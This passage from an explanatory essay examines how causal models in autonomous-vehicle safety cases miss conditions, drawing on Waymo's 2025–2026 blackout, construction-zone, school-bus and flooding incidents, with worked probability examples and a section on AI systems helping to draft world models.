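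In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed around noon and caused its cars no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above usual, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It counted 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had ordinary causes such as congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation.

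A causal graph drawn beforehand would almost certainly have included "dark signal", since the software had a rule for it, and probably the request to the agent as well. It would probably have omitted the number of other cars asking for help at the same moment, because it would cover only one vehicle and its surroundings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any delay. At 50, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes, a delay that a test with a single dark signal would not reveal.

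The usual formulas for causal effects assume no interference, meaning that setting a variable for one unit does not affect the outcomes of other units. This assumption fails here because darkening the signal for one car and darkening it for 829 cars are different interventions. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that such gridlock may be difficult to clear for an operator that treats each vehicle as independent.

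The power cut was also a shared cause, like the hidden condition in the sensor example, because it raised the demand for remote help and may have reduced the supply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and Waymo began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests, so it is unclear whether lost connections stalled any cars. A modeller who drew arrows from the power supply to the signals, the phone network and the depots would at least have had a reason to ask what happens when all three fail. Waymo has since added a variable that marks a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

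### Roadworks and a second hazard

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which may have acted together: the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and it failed to recognise the construction zone.

Any reasonable graph of freeway driving would include both construction zones and other hazards, but their combined effect is hard to estimate. Suppose separate tests show that the car chooses a dangerous lane in 1 of 10,000 encounters with cones and 1 of 10,000 encounters with debris. Adding the effects gives a probability of 2 in 10,000 when both are present. If the planner gives avoiding debris priority over avoiding cones, and the only way around the debris leads between the cones, the true probability may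 be close to 1.

Arrows from both conditions to the choice of lane allow for such an interaction, but someone still has to test for it. Testing every pair of road conditions would take hundreds of tests. A planner with ten goals has only 45 pairs of goals that can conflict, and the engineers know the goals, so testing those pairs first would have been a practical way to find this failure.

### School buses and a software release

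Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The 20 August release changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

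A graph of the driving environment would have included the bus, its lights and its stop arm, but none of these explains the failure. The missing variable is internal to the car. It is the car's inference that it is blocking someone. Zou and colleagues include system-internal conditions in their models, so a graph like theirs could have had one arrow from predicted intentions to this inference and another from the inference to moving off. Before August, the second arrow would have looked harmless at school buses, because the car hardly ever inferred that it was blocking someone there.

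The release replaced the equation for predicted intentions, which made every estimate downstream of it outdated. An engineer could have used the graph to list the tests to repeat. The list would have included tests of waiting for a school bus, but also tests of most other things the car does, since nearly every planning decision depends on predictions. The graph would have been more useful if the engineers had also known which predictions had changed the most.

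### Detecting an unfamiliar condition

One way to handle causes missing from the model is to have the vehicle detect them. A novelty detector compares the current sensor data with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Suppose it flags 95% of scenes with an unfamiliar condition and 0.1% of ordinary scenes. If 1 scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, a million scenes include 10 unfamiliar ones and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. At one scene every ten seconds, each car has a false alarm roughly every three hours. If a fleet of 1,000 cars passed every alarm to a remote agent, it would send 360 needless requests an hour.

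A novelty detector would also have missed the school-bus failure, since the buses looked the same as before and only the software was new.

A vehicle can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that a flooded creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

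In another case, the human fallback failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did five other vehicles during the same stop.

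A causal graph allows a different kind of monitor that checks whether measured effects match their measured causes. If the temperature and the dry road imply good grip but the wheels slip, something is missing from the graph, perhaps oil or gravel. This check needs no earlier examples of the missing condition and works even if the camera image looks ordinary. However, it works only if the car can measure an effect, so a pedestrian whom both sensors miss produces no discrepancy until it is too late to avoid a collision.

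### Stopping or staying away

A vehicle outside its ODD usually hands control to a driver or stops. One robotaxi stopped at the kerb does little harm, but dozens stopped in dark junctions can delay an ambulance. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about stopped vehicles, including how many may stop at once and how quickly people can move them. To support it, an assessor would need figures such as the number of remote operators per car. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give that ratio or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

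Avoiding a dangerous condition works better if someone can forecast it. On the day of the April flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude additional times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction relies on upstream causes of the flood, such as heavy rain and a low-lying road, which are easier to identify in advance than the depth of the water ahead. The same approach would not have helped with a substation fire, which gave no warning.

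### Inferring a state that nobody measured

If a condition is in the graph but no sensor measures it, the vehicle can sometimes infer it from its effects. Take a car that meets a dark traffic signal. Suppose an isolated fault darkens 1 signal in 1,000, while a large power cut affects 1 drive in 10,000 and darkens 90% of the signals along the way. After one dark signal, the probability of a power cut is

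(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 8%.

After a second one in a row, it is

(0.0001 × 0.9²) / (0.0001 × 0.9² + 0.9999 × 0.001²) = 99%.

A car that makes this calculation, or shares its observations with the fleet, could identify a blackout within two junctions.

Some states also have to persist in the model after the evidence for them is out of view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a recall in November 2026 that followed a collision at a junction. The car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. A model with a variable for "an officer is directing traffic" could keep its value for a while, because an officer who disappears behind a truck is probably still directing traffic.

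Both inferences depend on someone having named the state. An analyst can add an unnamed common cause to the sensor example and estimate its frequency from the joint misses, which would correct the predicted risk. But the car couldn't use this estimate on the road. When only the camera misses an object, the hidden condition is absent. When both sensors miss it, there is a 91% probability that the condition is present, but nothing prompts the car to calculate this.

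### Learning from the fleet

Field monitoring can reveal omitted causes after release, and the school-bus case shows how long it may take to find and fix them. The August software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increased rate of such events. The fix reached the last cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. That delay may be tolerable for a failure that led to citations and no collisions, but it would be far too long for one that is usually fatal.

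An operator also has to know what to search for, because driving past a bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger an airbag or emergency braking. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta. The bus in Austin had exterior cameras to record drivers who fail to stop, and the school district there reported several incidents. Such outside records are valuable because they can capture failures that the car's own system misses.

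A repair can close one causal path and leave others open. The January incident in Austin happened after the recall fix, because the agent gave a wrong answer. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had failed, since most of the known violations had occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Failures in construction zones followed a similar pattern. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to detect closures. In May, its cars in the Bay Area drove in between the cones, and Waymo updated the software in June. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after further incidents, and the company recalled its software over closed freeway lanes.

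The thirteen entries into construction zones in April and May happened on only three dates, so an analyst who adds such events to a causal model should not count them all as independent.

### Conditions seen only once

Nobody can list the conditions that a fleet has never met, but there is a way to estimate how often they will occur. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N observations include n₁ kinds that have each occurred exactly once, then

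P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N.

The reason is that if one observation is removed at random, its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind occurred once, which has probability n₁/N. If a fleet has logged a million encounters and 40 conditions appear in the log once each, about 1 encounter in 25,000 will involve a condition new to the fleet.

This estimates how often new conditions occur, not how dangerous they are. Encounters with new conditions add 4 collisions per 100 million encounters if 1 in 1,000 of them leads to a collision, and 4,000 if all of them do. The developer could narrow this range by assuming that new conditions resemble the recent ones, but the worst new conditions may be dangerous because they differ from those.

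The result also depends on what counts as an observation. After one December day, Waymo's log contained more than 7,000 encounters with dark signals, so counting encounters would make a citywide power cut look familiar. Counting days is more sensible. If five conditions have each occurred on only one of 1,000 days, the chance of meeting a new one is about 0.5% a day, and nearly two new conditions are expected a year. This estimate assumes that future days resemble past ones, which a new city or a major software release can make untrue. It also leaves out any condition that nobody recognises as new, such as salt on the sensors.

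### AI systems as model builders

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, the proposal for machine-checked safety proofs, want AI systems to help write the world models and search them for errors. An AI system can go through crash reports, traffic law and the planner's code, and suggest more conditions than a team of experts would have time to consider. The code seems the most promising source. It contained the feature that moved cars out of the way of buses, so a system asked for every reason the planner might leave a stop could have listed that feature. Judgements about traffic call for more caution, because Chembu and colleagues' reviewers changed 46% of the causal graphs a language model had drawn.

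The York researchers accept that a causal model leaves some uncertainty. Burton and colleagues claim only that their recommended extensions, including causal models, may partly close the gaps in assurance. Zou and colleagues intend run-time monitoring to counteract the insufficiencies that remain in the AI. Part of the uncertainty concerns the fidelity of the causal model, and it remains even if an AI writes the model.

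Having a second AI system list the relevant conditions separately can give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose the first system lists 80 conditions and the second lists 60, of which 48 are also on the first list. The second system found 48/80 = 60% of the first list. If it found the same share of all relevant conditions, there are 60/0.6 = 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both.

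This calculation assumes independence, as the one for the two sensors did. Two systems trained on much the same text will tend to list the same conditions and omit the same ones. If 57 conditions were on both lists, the estimated total would be 84, and only about one would seem to be missing, however many both systems had overlooked. A developer would get a more reliable estimate by comparing the AI system's list with one from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or school-bus drivers' reports.
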